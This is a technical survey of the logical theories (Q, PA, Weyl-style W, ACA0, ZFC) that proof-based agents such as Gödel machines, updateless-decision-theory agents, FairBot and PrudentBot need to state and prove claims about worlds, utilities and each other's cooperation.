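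If a successor proved that a program never deletes a file, an agent with such a theory could rely on that proof for any number of steps that the agent can show is not unusually large. But with no growth axioms, the agent could not prove that every day has a next day. With the axioms for adding 1 and for addition, it could prove this, but still not that every number has a square.

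## 2003 to 2013: what a theory must express about worlds and utilities

To prove that an action serves its goal, an agent needs a theory that can describe the action, the world and the goal. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) lists what such a description must contain. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It runs an ordinary problem solver while searching for a new program and a proof that switching to that program gives higher utility than carrying on as before. When the search succeeds, it switches.

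The machine's axioms fall into six groups:

- Hardware axioms describe how the machine's state changes from one cycle to the next.
- Reward axioms give the costs of computing and acting, and the value of inputs. In one example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms state what the designer knows about how inputs depend on earlier outputs. They may allow every computable probability distribution, or fix the environment completely.
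- Uncertainty and string axioms are the standard axioms of arithmetic, calculus, probability and statistics, with rules for handling strings of bits.
- Initial state axioms give the contents of the memory at the start, including the machine's own program.
- Utility axioms define the quantity to maximise, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

The machine can also turn the current contents of part of its memory into a theorem, so it does not have to prove what it has already observed.

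Schmidhuber leaves the choice of mathematical axioms open. They must be strong enough to prove that useful rewrites are useful, and he suggests including all the traditional axioms of probability. He mentions ZFC only as an example of a system with unprovable truths. He ends the paper by asking which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms to save the machine the time of proving them from scratch.

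PA can describe any world that a program can simulate, as well as many real-valued utilities, even though calculus and probability seem to need more than a theory of whole numbers.

### Worlds as numbers

PA has no symbols for memory or time, but it can describe a computation as a finite sequence of states. Gödel found a way to code any finite sequence of numbers by two numbers, a and b. Entry i, counting from 0, is the remainder of a on division by 1 + (i + 1)·b. For example, 56 and 2 code the sequence 2, 1, 0, because 56 leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, 1 on division by 5 and 0 on division by 7. PA can define remainders with bounded quantifiers, and it can prove that one can always extend a coded sequence by another entry.

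Consider a delivery robot whose world has two registers, x for units of fuel and y for waiting parcels. It starts with x = 2 and y = 3. In each step with fuel left, the robot uses one unit and delivers one parcel if any are waiting. When the fuel is 0, it spends the step refuelling to 2 units, and one new parcel arrives. The formula Next(x, y, u, v) means that u and v are the values one step after x and y:

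(x ≠ 0 ∧ u + 1 = x ∧ (v + 1 = y ∨ (y = 0 ∧ v = 0))) ∨ (x = 0 ∧ u = 2 ∧ v = y + 1)

Let a and b code the fuel levels f_0, f_1 and so on, and let c and d code the numbers of waiting parcels p_0, p_1 and so on. The formula History(t) means that these numbers describe the first t steps correctly:

f_0 = 2 ∧ p_0 = 3 ∧ ∀i < t Next(f_i, p_i, f_(i+1), p_(i+1))

The goal "at some time no parcel is waiting" is then this sentence of arithmetic:

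∃t ∃a ∃b ∃c ∃d (History(t) ∧ p_t = 0)

The sentence is true. The states are (2, 3), (1, 2), (0, 1), (2, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and then the world repeats (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0) forever.

Any other computable world can be described the same way, with a longer formula in place of Next. The agent's policy is also a program, so it can be coded as a number, which Next can include. PA can then express comparisons between the outcomes of different policies, which an agent needs when it searches for proofs about its own actions.

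### Goals by quantifier form

The goals a designer can give this robot differ in logical form. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as one, because PA can code several numbers as a single number.

- "At most 3 parcels are waiting at every time up to 1,000" is Δ0. One can calculate a bound below which some code for the first 1,000 steps must lie, so every quantifier can be bounded.
- "At most 3 parcels are ever waiting" is Π1: ∀t ∀a ∀b ∀c ∀d (History(t) → p_t ≤ 3).
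- "At some time no parcel is waiting" is Σ1, as shown above.
- "No parcel is waiting at infinitely many times" is Π2: ∀n ∃t ∃a ∃b ∃c ∃d (t > n ∧ History(t) ∧ p_t = 0).

Q can prove the Δ0 and Σ1 goals by computing the world's state for enough steps. The other two goals need induction. PA proves them by showing that from step 5 onwards the state is always (0, 0), (2, 1) or (1, 0), because each of these states leads to another on the list. Π1 goals also make it easier to trust a successor, since a consistent theory containing Q has no false Π1 theorems.

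Some worlds are harder to reason about in PA. Suppose a machine runs the Goodstein sequence from 0, then the one from 1, then the one from 2, and so on, ringing a bell whenever a sequence reaches 0. The machine is simple, and PA can express the claim that the bell rings infinitely often. But this claim is equivalent to Goodstein's theorem, so PA cannot prove it, although PA with its reflection schema can.

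The same classes sort goals by whether observations can confirm or refute them. In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue *Second-Order Logic*, readers debate whether "this machine never halts" counts as a prediction, since nobody can watch the machine run forever, though seeing it halt once would refute the claim. As one commenter notes, "this machine halts" is more troublesome because it gives no computable estimate of when one might see the machine halt. A Π2 goal such as the ringing bell is worse still, because no finite number of observations could confirm or refute it.

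If a goal depends on unpredictable inputs, it may not be expressible in the language of PA. Suppose that 0 or 1 parcels may arrive at each step, and the goal is that, whatever arrives, the depot will be empty at some time. This goal quantifies over all infinite sequences of arrivals, and PA has no variables for infinite sequences. But because there are only two options at each step, König's lemma gives an equivalent Σ1 sentence, which says that there is a time t by which every sequence of t arrivals has led to an empty depot. If any number of parcels may arrive at a step, there may be no such common time, and some goals of this kind have no equivalent in the language of PA. Second-order arithmetic can state them directly, using a variable that ranges over all sets of numbers.

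### Real-valued utilities

PA can code a fraction as a pair of whole numbers. A real number is then a sequence of fractions q_0, q_1 and so on, where q_n differs from the real number by at most 1/2^n. If a program outputs the sequence, the program's code can stand for the real number. Real numbers in this sense need very little arithmetic. Fernandes and Ferreira's *Groundwork for Weak Analysis* develops real numbers and continuous functions in a theory whose provably total functions are those computable in polynomial time, and shows that this theory is interpretable in Q.

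An infinite discounted sum is one such real number. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1, discounted to 1/2^(t+1), at each time t when no parcel is waiting. After the first n terms, the remaining terms add at most 1/2^n, so the partial sums give the approximations needed in PA. In the world above, the depot is empty at time 5 and at every later time that is not a multiple of 3, so the utility is exactly 5/224.

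Suppose the robot could instead refuel to 3 units each time. The terms for times 0 to 8 add up to 13/512 under the new policy and 11/512 under the old one. The remaining terms can add at most 1/512 to the old policy's total, so the new policy is better. This short calculation is a proof that can be carried out in Q.

In general, when programs compute both reward sequences, "A has greater discounted utility than B" is a Σ1 sentence, because if it is true, some finite calculation shows it. "A has at least as much discounted utility as B" is Π1, because it is true exactly when no finite calculation shows that B's is greater.

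The difference matters for the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber gives two versions, one that requires a proof that switching is better and one that requires only a proof that it is no worse. With discounted utilities, a very weak theory can prove every true "better" claim, but a consistent theory may also prove false ones. A consistent theory containing Q never proves a false "no worse" claim, but it may fail to prove some true ones. Schmidhuber's theorem that the machine's rewrites are optimal assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but the "better" version with infinite discounted sums needs the stronger assumption of 1-consistency. If the machine has a known, finite lifetime and a program can compute all the rewards exactly, consistency is enough.

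Without discounting, the formulas become longer. "The long-run average reward is at least 1/2" means that for every k there is a time after which the average stays above 1/2 − 1/k. This is a Π3 sentence, and PA can prove it for the robot, whose average reward tends to 2/3.

### Probabilities over infinite histories

A probability measure over infinite histories assigns probabilities to sets of infinite sequences, but we can describe it by giving only the probability μ(w) that the history begins with w, for each finite string w. The empty string must have probability 1, and μ(w) must equal the sum of the probabilities of all one-step continuations of w. By a standard theorem, these values determine the probabilities of all the usual sets of histories. If a program can approximate the values to any desired accuracy, PA can represent the measure by the program's code.

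If there are finitely many possible inputs at each step, there are finitely many histories of length n, and averaging their partial sums, weighted by μ, gives the expected discounted utility to within 1/2^n. So a statement comparing two policies by expected utility is again Σ1 or Π1. "The probability of ever failing is at most 1%" is Π1, because it means that for every n the probability of failing within n steps is at most 1%. "With probability 1, the goal is achieved infinitely often" is Π2.

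Even optimal policies can often be defined in arithmetic. Suppose the agent has finitely many actions and observations, and a program can compute how likely each observation is after each history and action. The best expected utility attainable after each history is then a computable real number, and the rule "take the first action on the list that is at least as good as every other" defines an optimal policy. This policy may not be computable, because no program can always distinguish two equal real numbers from two that are extremely close. But ACA0, the theory that adds arithmetically definable sets to PA, proves that the policy exists.

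An agent that wants to use general theorems about measures needs variables for sets of numbers. Reverse mathematics is the study of which axioms particular theorems require, usually over a weak theory called RCA0, whose sets are roughly those that a program can decide. Brown, Giusto and Simpson, in *Vitali's Theorem and WWKL*, show that RCA0 proves that the measure of a union of disjoint open sets is the sum of their measures, even for infinitely many sets. They also show that several well-known theorems of measure theory are equivalent, over RCA0, to a principle called WWKL. Applied to histories, WWKL means roughly that if the probability of satisfying a condition for n steps stays above some fixed positive number for all n, then some infinite history satisfies it forever. ACA0 proves WWKL, so an agent can use these theorems without any arithmetical assumptions beyond PA.

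These results still rely on coding. *On the logical and computational properties of the Vitali covering theorem* (2019) explains that a Turing machine cannot directly take a measurable function as input, so theories based on computation use countable stand-ins. *Algorithmic randomness, reverse mathematics, and the dominated convergence theorem* (2011) describes the usual choice for integrable functions, which is to represent each one by a sequence that approaches it, drawn from a countable list of simple test functions. Two functions that differ only on a set of measure zero count as the same. This works well for calculating expected utilities, but it makes textbook definitions harder to recognise.

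### Feferman's W

Feferman designed a theory, W, that avoids much of this coding. He named it after Hermann Weyl, who had rebuilt part of analysis on a similar basis in 1918. W has variables for numbers, functions, functions of functions and so on. It is a conservative extension of PA, which means that every arithmetical sentence it proves is already a theorem of PA. Feferman (1997) conjectured in *Scientifically applicable mathematics in weak systems*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, that W covers all or almost all of the mathematics that science uses.

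The notes behind this conjecture appeared later, with a new introduction, as Feferman (2013), *How a Little Bit goes a Long Way*. They use a system closely related to W. Feferman starts with a basic system that has numbers, types and functions, and gives a short argument that it is conservative over PA:

1. Take any structure in which the axioms of PA hold.
2. Add a type for each collection of its numbers that an arithmetical formula defines, and let programs play the part of functions between types.
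3. All the axioms of the new system then hold, and the numbers are the same as before.
4. If PA does not prove a sentence, the sentence fails in some structure of this kind. It still fails after the types have been added, so the new system does not prove it either.

Analysis also needs an operator μ (unrelated to the probability measure above) that takes a function f on the natural numbers and returns the smallest n with f(n) = 0, if there is one. No program can do this for every f. With this operator and full induction, the system would prove induction up to ε0 and so go beyond PA. Feferman therefore restricts induction to sets with a function that decides membership, and restricts recursion to functions whose values are numbers. The restricted system is again conservative over PA.

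The restricted system proves all of nineteenth-century analysis and much of the twentieth century's, including the Lebesgue integral and large parts of functional analysis. Its operator μ is also useful in measure theory more generally, because it provides countable unions of sets of real numbers. *Measure theory and higher order arithmetic* (2013) combines μ with a higher-order version of ACA0. Together they form the weakest system that can state the textbook definition of a measure.

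Feferman knew of two proposals in physics that seemed to go beyond W. One used spaces too large for any countable set of points to approximate every other point, and he saw no obvious way to treat these spaces in W. The other used sets of real numbers that have no measure, which W does not prove to exist. Feferman said that both proposals were controversial, and that George Papanicolaou, an applied mathematician he had consulted, could think of no compelling physical case where either kind of object was essential. This is evidence about the physics of the time, and Feferman did not claim to know what later science would need.

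For an agent with arithmetical goals, W is as safe as PA but no more powerful. If PA is sound, W's theorems about programs are true, but W cannot prove that the Goodstein machine keeps ringing its bell, because PA cannot. W does let the agent state and use ordinary analysis directly, often with shorter proofs.

### What only set theory adds

A deterministic policy assigns an action to each finite history, so one can code it as a set of numbers, and second-order arithmetic can quantify over all policies. A set of policies is then a set of sets of numbers. Formulas of second-order arithmetic can define particular sets of policies, such as the set of all policies that never delete a file, but the theory has no variables for arbitrary sets of policies. It also has none for arbitrary utility functions. *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility* contains an agent model whose utility function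 can assign any value to any infinite history of a machine. A claim about all such functions needs at least one more level of sets, which ZFC has, along with many others.

PA can describe some uncomputable worlds without the help of set theory. For example, if a lamp is on at time t exactly when the t-th program halts, no program can predict the lamp, but PA can describe it by a Σ1 formula. PA cannot describe, in its own language, a lamp that is on at time t exactly when the t-th sentence of arithmetic is true, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic. Second-order arithmetic and ZFC can describe this second lamp. But stronger theories have limits of the same kind. By the same theorem, ZFC cannot describe a lamp that shows which sentences of set theory are true.

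ZFC is also convenient. Friedman (2018), in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, calls it the accepted standard for mathematical proof, so an agent with ZFC could use published theorems almost unchanged. Proofs in weaker theories can take much more work. Friedman (2006), in *Weaker foundations for FLT*, quotes Robert Solovay's opinion that compressing the proof of Fermat's last theorem into PA would be a heroic task, if it is possible at all. But Friedman has conjectured, according to nLab's *effects of foundations on core mathematics*, that a small fragment of PA proves every theorem about finite objects published in the *Annals of Mathematics*, which would include Fermat's.

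### Whether coding is enough

Schmidhuber considers the objection that the real world may be uncomputable. He replies that physics textbooks contain only finite strings of symbols, even when their theorems are about uncountably many real numbers. A machine can use such theorems to find a good strategy, and if no proof exists, humans have no basic advantage over it.

An agent can even treat set theory as a hypothesis within arithmetic. "ZFC proves that this program never halts" is a sentence of PA, and the agent can check the proof in PA. The claim that ZFC is right whenever it proves that a program never halts is also a sentence of PA, and PA proves it equivalent to Con(ZFC). The agent can therefore consider whether to trust ZFC's results about programs, and even add their correctness as an axiom, without reasoning about infinite sets.

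The opposing argument is that an agent can never come to believe a hypothesis that its theory cannot state. In *Second-Order Logic*, one speaker applies this argument to time. An agent that knew induction only as PA's infinite list of axioms would need separate evidence for each one. Second-order logic states induction once, for all properties, and an agent could adopt that statement as a hypothesis about time. The other speaker replies that a designer could teach an agent to learn infinite lists of axioms. The usual proof rules for second-order logic are also the rules of a first-order theory with two sorts of objects, so the agent could use a first-order set theory instead.

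The lamp that shows arithmetical truth helps to decide between these positions. If PA is given a new symbol for "the lamp is on at time t", the agent can state, for each sentence A, that the lamp for A is on if and only if A holds. It can learn these statements one at a time, but no finite number of them gives the general law. To state the law, the agent needs rules that cover all A at once, such as "the lamp for 'not A' is on exactly when the lamp for A is off", and PA with the new symbol can express them. If the agent also accepts induction for formulas that mention the lamp, it can prove that the lamp is on for every theorem of PA and off for 0 = 1, which gives Con(PA).

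The objection is therefore correct about a language that can never grow, but it does not show that an agent must begin with ZFC, because a designer can let the agent add symbols for new features of its world. As the lamp shows, adding symbols may also let the agent prove more about numbers, so the designer has to treat it as a change of base theory.

For each goal or subject, the table below gives a theory that can state it and handle ordinary cases. The table assumes that programs compute the worlds, rewards and probabilities. Except in the Δ0 and Σ1 rows, the listed theory cannot prove some true cases.

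| Goal or subject | Form | Sufficient theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safe until a fixed time | Δ0 | Q |
| Achieved at some time | Σ1 | Q |
| Achieved at some time whatever the inputs, with finitely many options per step | Σ1 | Q, after the translation by König's lemma |
| Greater expected discounted utility | Σ1 | Q |
| Safe forever | Π1 | PA |
| At least as much expected discounted utility | Π1 | PA |
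| Probability of ever failing at most 1% | Π1 | PA |
| Achieved infinitely often, surely or with probability 1 | Π2 | PA; with its reflection schema for the Goodstein machine |
| Long-run average reward at least 1/2 | Π3 | PA |
| Achieved at some time whatever the inputs, with unlimited options per step | "For every set of numbers", then an arithmetical formula | Second-order arithmetic |
| General theorems about integrals and measures | Variables for sets or functions | ACA0 or W |
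| Arbitrary sets of policies or utility functions | Variables for sets of sets of numbers | ZFC |

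## 2010 to 2016: PA and its consistency extensions in decision problems

A proof-based agent has to compare several actions, although it will take only one. From 2010 a small group of researchers, many of them connected with the forum LessWrong or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how an agent could do this by searching for proofs in PA. PA was enough for most of their purposes, but some problems required adding consistency statements to it.

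### An agent that searches for proofs about itself

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) modelled the agent and its world as two computer programs. The world program runs the agent program and returns a utility, and the agent can read the code of both. The agent searches all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "if the agent takes action a, the utility is u", then takes the action with the highest u.

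Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A second box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent can take the second box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). In his version the predictor runs the agent program, so the prediction is always right. The world's code is enough to prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

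Other theorems could mislead the agent, because "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the agent could prove that it does not two-box, it could also prove that two-boxing yields a billion dollars. Slepnev argued that this cannot happen if the axioms are consistent. An agent that found such a proof would two-box to get the billion. Simulating the agent program in PA would then prove that the agent two-boxes, contradicting the proof that it does not.

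The limit on proof length is an arbitrary number in the agent's code. Without a limit, though, an agent that stops at the first proofs it finds may act on a misleading theorem. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presented a version without a limit, based on an idea that he and Vladimir Nesov had developed. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. The new agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether a theory S proves a given sentence. It follows these steps:

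1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action a, take a.
2. For each action a, find a u such that S proves "if the agent takes a, the utility is u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem, S proved that one-boxing yields $42. S also proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so S would prove that the agent does not one-box. By step 1, the agent would then one-box, making that theorem false. So if S is sound, it proves only the correct utility for each of the two actions, and the agent one-boxes.

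### Which consistency statements the agent relies on

At first Slepnev wrote that a theory with such a theorem would be inconsistent, but he changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, wrote out the proofs for PA and found that two consistency statements are enough. His agent is a formula of arithmetic that refers to itself by means of the diagonal lemma. It chooses between two actions, C and D, by these rules:

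1. If PA proves that the agent takes C, take D.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves that the agent takes D, take C.
3. Otherwise, if PA proves that C pays some amount a and D pays some smaller amount b, take C.
4. Otherwise, take D.

The main lemma has four parts:

- If PA proves that the agent takes C, then PA is inconsistent. By P1, PA also proves that it has this theorem, so by rule 1 it proves that the agent takes D.
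- If PA is inconsistent, the agent takes D. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so rule 1 applies.
- If PA proves that the agent takes D, then PA+1 is inconsistent. PA proves that rule 1 or rule 2 applies, and rule 2 leads to C, so PA proves that rule 1 applies. By the first part, PA then proves its own inconsistency.
- If PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, the agent takes C. In this case PA proves its own inconsistency, so by the second part it proves that the agent takes D, and rule 2 applies.

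So Con(PA) guarantees that rule 1 never applies, and Con(PA+1) guarantees that neither rule 1 nor rule 2 does. The agent searches only for proofs in PA, but a designer who wants to prove that the agent never plays chicken needs Con(PA+1), which is an axiom of PA+2 and not a theorem of PA+1.

An agent that searched the unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA) would play chicken in every problem. This theory proves its own inconsistency, so it proves that rule 1 applies and that the agent takes D. But the theory is in fact consistent, so rule 2 applies instead, and the agent takes C even if C pays nothing and D pays a million dollars.

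The same division into cases lets PA prove that two copies of the agent cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). In Nisan's version, each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. PA cannot tell which of the following cases holds, but it proves that the copies act alike in all of them:

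- If PA is inconsistent, both copies take D.
- If PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, both take C.
- If PA+1 is consistent, a copy takes C only if PA proves that C pays it more than D. C can pay 1 or −1, and D can pay 0 or 2, so PA must have proved that C pays 1 and D pays 0. This means that the copies act alike. The same theorem shows that C is better for the other copy, which therefore takes C too.

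Since PA proves that the copies act alike, it proves that C yields 1 and D yields 0. So if PA+1 is consistent, both copies cooperate.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent without a separate chicken step. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its list of actions and takes the first one that PA proves leads to that outcome. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, PA would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, so the agent would take it unless PA proved the same of an earlier action on the list.

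They attribute this agent's success to the consistency of PA, but for actions after the first on the list, the argument needs PA to have no false Σ1 theorems. If the agent searched for proofs in PA + ¬Con(PA) instead, that theory would prove that the first search succeeds and that the agent takes the first action, so it would also prove that the second action, if taken, leads to the best outcome. In fact the first search usually fails, and the agent takes the second action even if it is the worst.

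The method is also unreliable for judging other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", which yields 1, when "Med" would yield 2 and "High" would yield 3. PA proves that the program never returns "Med", and therefore proves that if it returns "Med", it gets 3. If the search reaches "Med" before "High", it wrongly identifies "Med" as the best choice.

### Why PA

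Slepnev's 2011 post names PA only as an example of a suitable theory. One reason PA suits these agents is that it can refer to programs and sentences by their codes. Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, illustrates this with an offer of chocolate. Let A mean that the agent says yes and U that it gets chocolate:

- U ↔ A
- A ↔ □(A → U)

The second line means that the agent says yes if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate. Each sentence may mention the other's code, so the diagonal lemma provides sentences that satisfy both lines. PA proves A → U from the first line, so A is true by the second line, and U follows.

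If the chocolate is for saying no, the first line becomes U ↔ ¬A. Then A → U is equivalent to ¬A, and the second line becomes A ↔ □¬A. If A were true, PA would prove ¬A. By P1 it would also prove □¬A, and therefore A. So if PA is consistent, A is false and the agent again gets its chocolate. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* notes that neither sentence has a free variable through which the action could affect the outcome; the two sentences are connected only through codes.

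The other reason is that PA satisfies P1 to P3, and therefore Löb's theorem. This matters when an agent's world contains other agents that search for proofs about it. ZFC also has both properties, so these problems give a designer no reason to prefer it to PA.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code, the simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) explains that this is fragile because two people may write the same program in slightly different ways. Slepnev had proposed a more flexible program, FairBot, in a 2010 LessWrong post. FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.

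When two FairBots with different code play each other, let F be the sentence that the first cooperates and G the sentence that the second cooperates. Each cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other does, so F ↔ □G and G ↔ □F. If PA proves F ∧ G, it proves both F and G, so both programs cooperate. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □(F ∧ G) → F ∧ G. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves F ∧ G, so both FairBots cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result for FairBots that only search proofs up to some large length, and these need no oracle.

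No opponent can exploit FairBot. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and PA is sound. But FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, when it could do better by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this with a second test involving DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with X if and only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
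- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

An agent needs some test of this kind to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Suppose an agent decides only by what PA proves about the opponent's move against it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so the agent makes the same move against both.

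PrudentBot's second test needs PA+1, because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot:

1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates.
2. PA proves, from DefectBot's code, that DefectBot defects.
3. So PA proves that DefectBot cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent.
4. Therefore FairBot defects against DefectBot if and only if PA is consistent.

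PA can carry out these steps, so "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent in PA to Con(PA). PA does not prove this statement, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but PA+1 does because Con(PA) is one of its axioms.

FairBot therefore passes the second test, and PA proves that it does. PA then proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. This has the same form as the two-FairBot case, and Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation. PrudentBot also cooperates with itself. PrudentBot could cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, so PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

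PrudentBot's second test needs to search a theory that proves the consistency of the theory its first test searches. If both tests searched PA, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against its own copies. It would also defect against its copies if both tests searched PA+1, because proving that this version defects against DefectBot requires Con(PA+1), which PA+1 cannot prove. The same problem would arise if both tests searched ZFC.

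The gap between the two theories can be larger. A FairBot that searches PA+4 defects against DefectBot if and only if PA+4 is consistent. PrudentBot cannot prove in PA+1 that this FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it defects against this FairBot. If PrudentBot used PA+5 in its second test, it would cooperate with this FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot and DefectBot.

No fixed extension of PA is enough for every opponent. For each number K there is a program, WaitFairBot_K, that cooperates if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates. Any proof that WaitFairBot_K cooperates also proves that PA+K is consistent. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+n therefore achieves mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K only if n > K, and Löb's theorem shows that n > K is sufficient.

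### Why the same results hold in ZFC

These arguments use only general facts about provability. Provability logic, or GL, collects such facts in a language with sentence letters, the usual connectives and □. It consists of propositional logic together with P1, P2 and a version of Löb's theorem stated inside the theory, □(□A → A) → □A.

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL is complete for PA. A formula is a theorem of GL if and only if PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing its letters with arithmetical sentences and reading □ as "PA proves". The theorem also holds for any stronger theory whose axioms a program can recognise and which has no false Σ1 theorems. ZFC and each of its extensions by large-cardinal axioms therefore have the same provability logic as PA, provided the theory in question has no false Σ1 theorems.

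Slepnev notes that a program can decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) translates his oracle agent into the language of GL, in which FairBot and PrudentBot can also be expressed. One can calculate which such agents cooperate by considering a series of hypothetical cases, or levels. At level 0, PA is inconsistent. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. The first two levels are the first two cases in Nisan's proof.

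The sentence □A holds at a level if and only if A holds at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so □A always holds there. For sentences about these agents, PA proves A if and only if A holds at every level, and PA+n proves A if and only if A holds at level n and every level above it. Since all these theories are consistent, the real outcome is the one that holds at every level from some point on.

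| Move | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot against CooperateBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |
| PrudentBot with PA in both tests, against its copy | C | D | D |

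In the third row, level 0 keeps PA from proving that FairBot defects. PA+1 leaves level 0 out, so it proves this.

Replacing PA with ZFC and PA+1 with ZFC + Con(ZFC) throughout changes no entry, but only for problems that refer solely to provability in the agents' own theories. Against an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is consistent, a FairBot that searches for proofs in ZFC cooperates, while one that searches for proofs in PA defects.

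### A PA agent meets a ZFC agent

Two designers may choose different base theories. Let F mean that a FairBot searching PA cooperates, and G that its opponent, a FairBot searching ZFC, cooperates. Write □ for provability in PA and □_Z for provability in ZFC. Then F ↔ □G and G ↔ □_Z F. PA can verify that ZFC proves every theorem of PA, once translated into the language of sets, so it proves □A → □_Z A for every arithmetical sentence A. PA then proves each of these lines:

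1. □(F ∧ G) → □G, by P1 and P2.
2. □(F ∧ G) → F, from line 1 and the definition of F.
3. □(F ∧ G) → □F, by P1 and P2.
4. □(F ∧ G) → □_Z F, from line 3, because ZFC proves whatever PA proves.
5. □(F ∧ G) → G, from line 4 and the definition of G.
6. □(F ∧ G) → F ∧ G, from lines 2 and 5.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both FairBots cooperate. The first FairBot, which searches for proofs in PA, cooperates because PA proves that the second will. The second, which searches in ZFC, cooperates because ZFC also proves that the first will. The first FairBot does not have to trust ZFC, or even assume that it is consistent.

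The argument works for any two theories that provably contain PA, even if they contradict each other. If one FairBot searches ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis and another searches ZFC plus its negation, they cooperate because both can find the proof in PA. But other opponents can exploit a FairBot that has a false axiom. For example, a FairBot that searches PA + ¬Con(PA) cooperates with an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, and that opponent defects.

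### Raising the theory step by step

Adding a consistency statement can also improve an agent's judgement of its own actions. Suppose action 1 pays $10, or nothing if PA proves that the agent does not take it, and action 2 pays $5. The agent searches for proofs in PA from the best outcome to the worst, checking action 1 first.

This agent takes action 2, although action 1 would have paid $10. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's first search would succeed and it would take action 1, which would pay nothing because PA would also prove that the agent does not take it. PA cannot rule this case out, so it does not prove that action 1 pays $10. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 can rule it out. If PA proved that this agent does not take action 1, PA would also prove that its first search succeeds and that it does take action 1, so PA would be inconsistent. PA+1 therefore proves that action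 1 pays $10, and the agent takes it.

The agent can therefore use a stronger theory for each search, starting with PA and moving on to PA+1, PA+2 and so on. Later searches can then use the consistency of the theories in earlier searches. Researchers conjectured that, in worlds where the payoff depends only on the agent's action and on what PA+m proves about that action, a predictor can foresee what such an agent does by using PA+m, where m is larger than the number of searches.

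The conjecture fails in a simple world where action α pays $10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, and nothing otherwise. Action β pays $5. With three outcomes and two actions, the agent makes at most six proof searches, using the theories PA through PA+5.

The agent takes β. If it took α, PA+100 would not prove that it takes β, because PA+100 is sound, so α would pay nothing. All the theories the agent searches are sound too, so it could take α only after finding a proof that α pays nothing. But before looking for that proof, it looks for a proof that β pays $5 and finds one.

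PA+100 nevertheless does not prove that the agent takes β, because it cannot prove its own consistency. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove that the agent takes β. PA would prove that this proof exists, and therefore that α pays $10. The agent's first search for a proof about α would then succeed, and it would take α. PA+102 does prove that the agent takes β, but that predictor would fail in the same way if the description of the world used PA+102 instead of PA+100.

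In another world of this kind, an agent that ignores proofs does better than one that relies on them. If PA+100 proves that the agent takes α, then α pays $5 and β pays $10. Otherwise both pay nothing. Suppose the proof-based agent considers β first. If PA+100 were inconsistent, PA would prove that β pays $10, and the agent would take β. So PA+100 does not prove that the agent takes α, and the agent gets nothing whatever it does. A program that always takes α gets $5, because PA+100 can prove from the program's code that it takes α.

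### Agent simulates predictor

A predictor could avoid these failures by using PA+Π1, which is PA with every true Π1 sentence, including Con(PA+100), added as an axiom. No program can decide which Π1 sentences are true. An oracle that decides whether ordinary programs halt can do so, but it cannot decide which sentences PA+Π1 proves. That requires a second-level oracle, which decides whether programs that use the first oracle halt.

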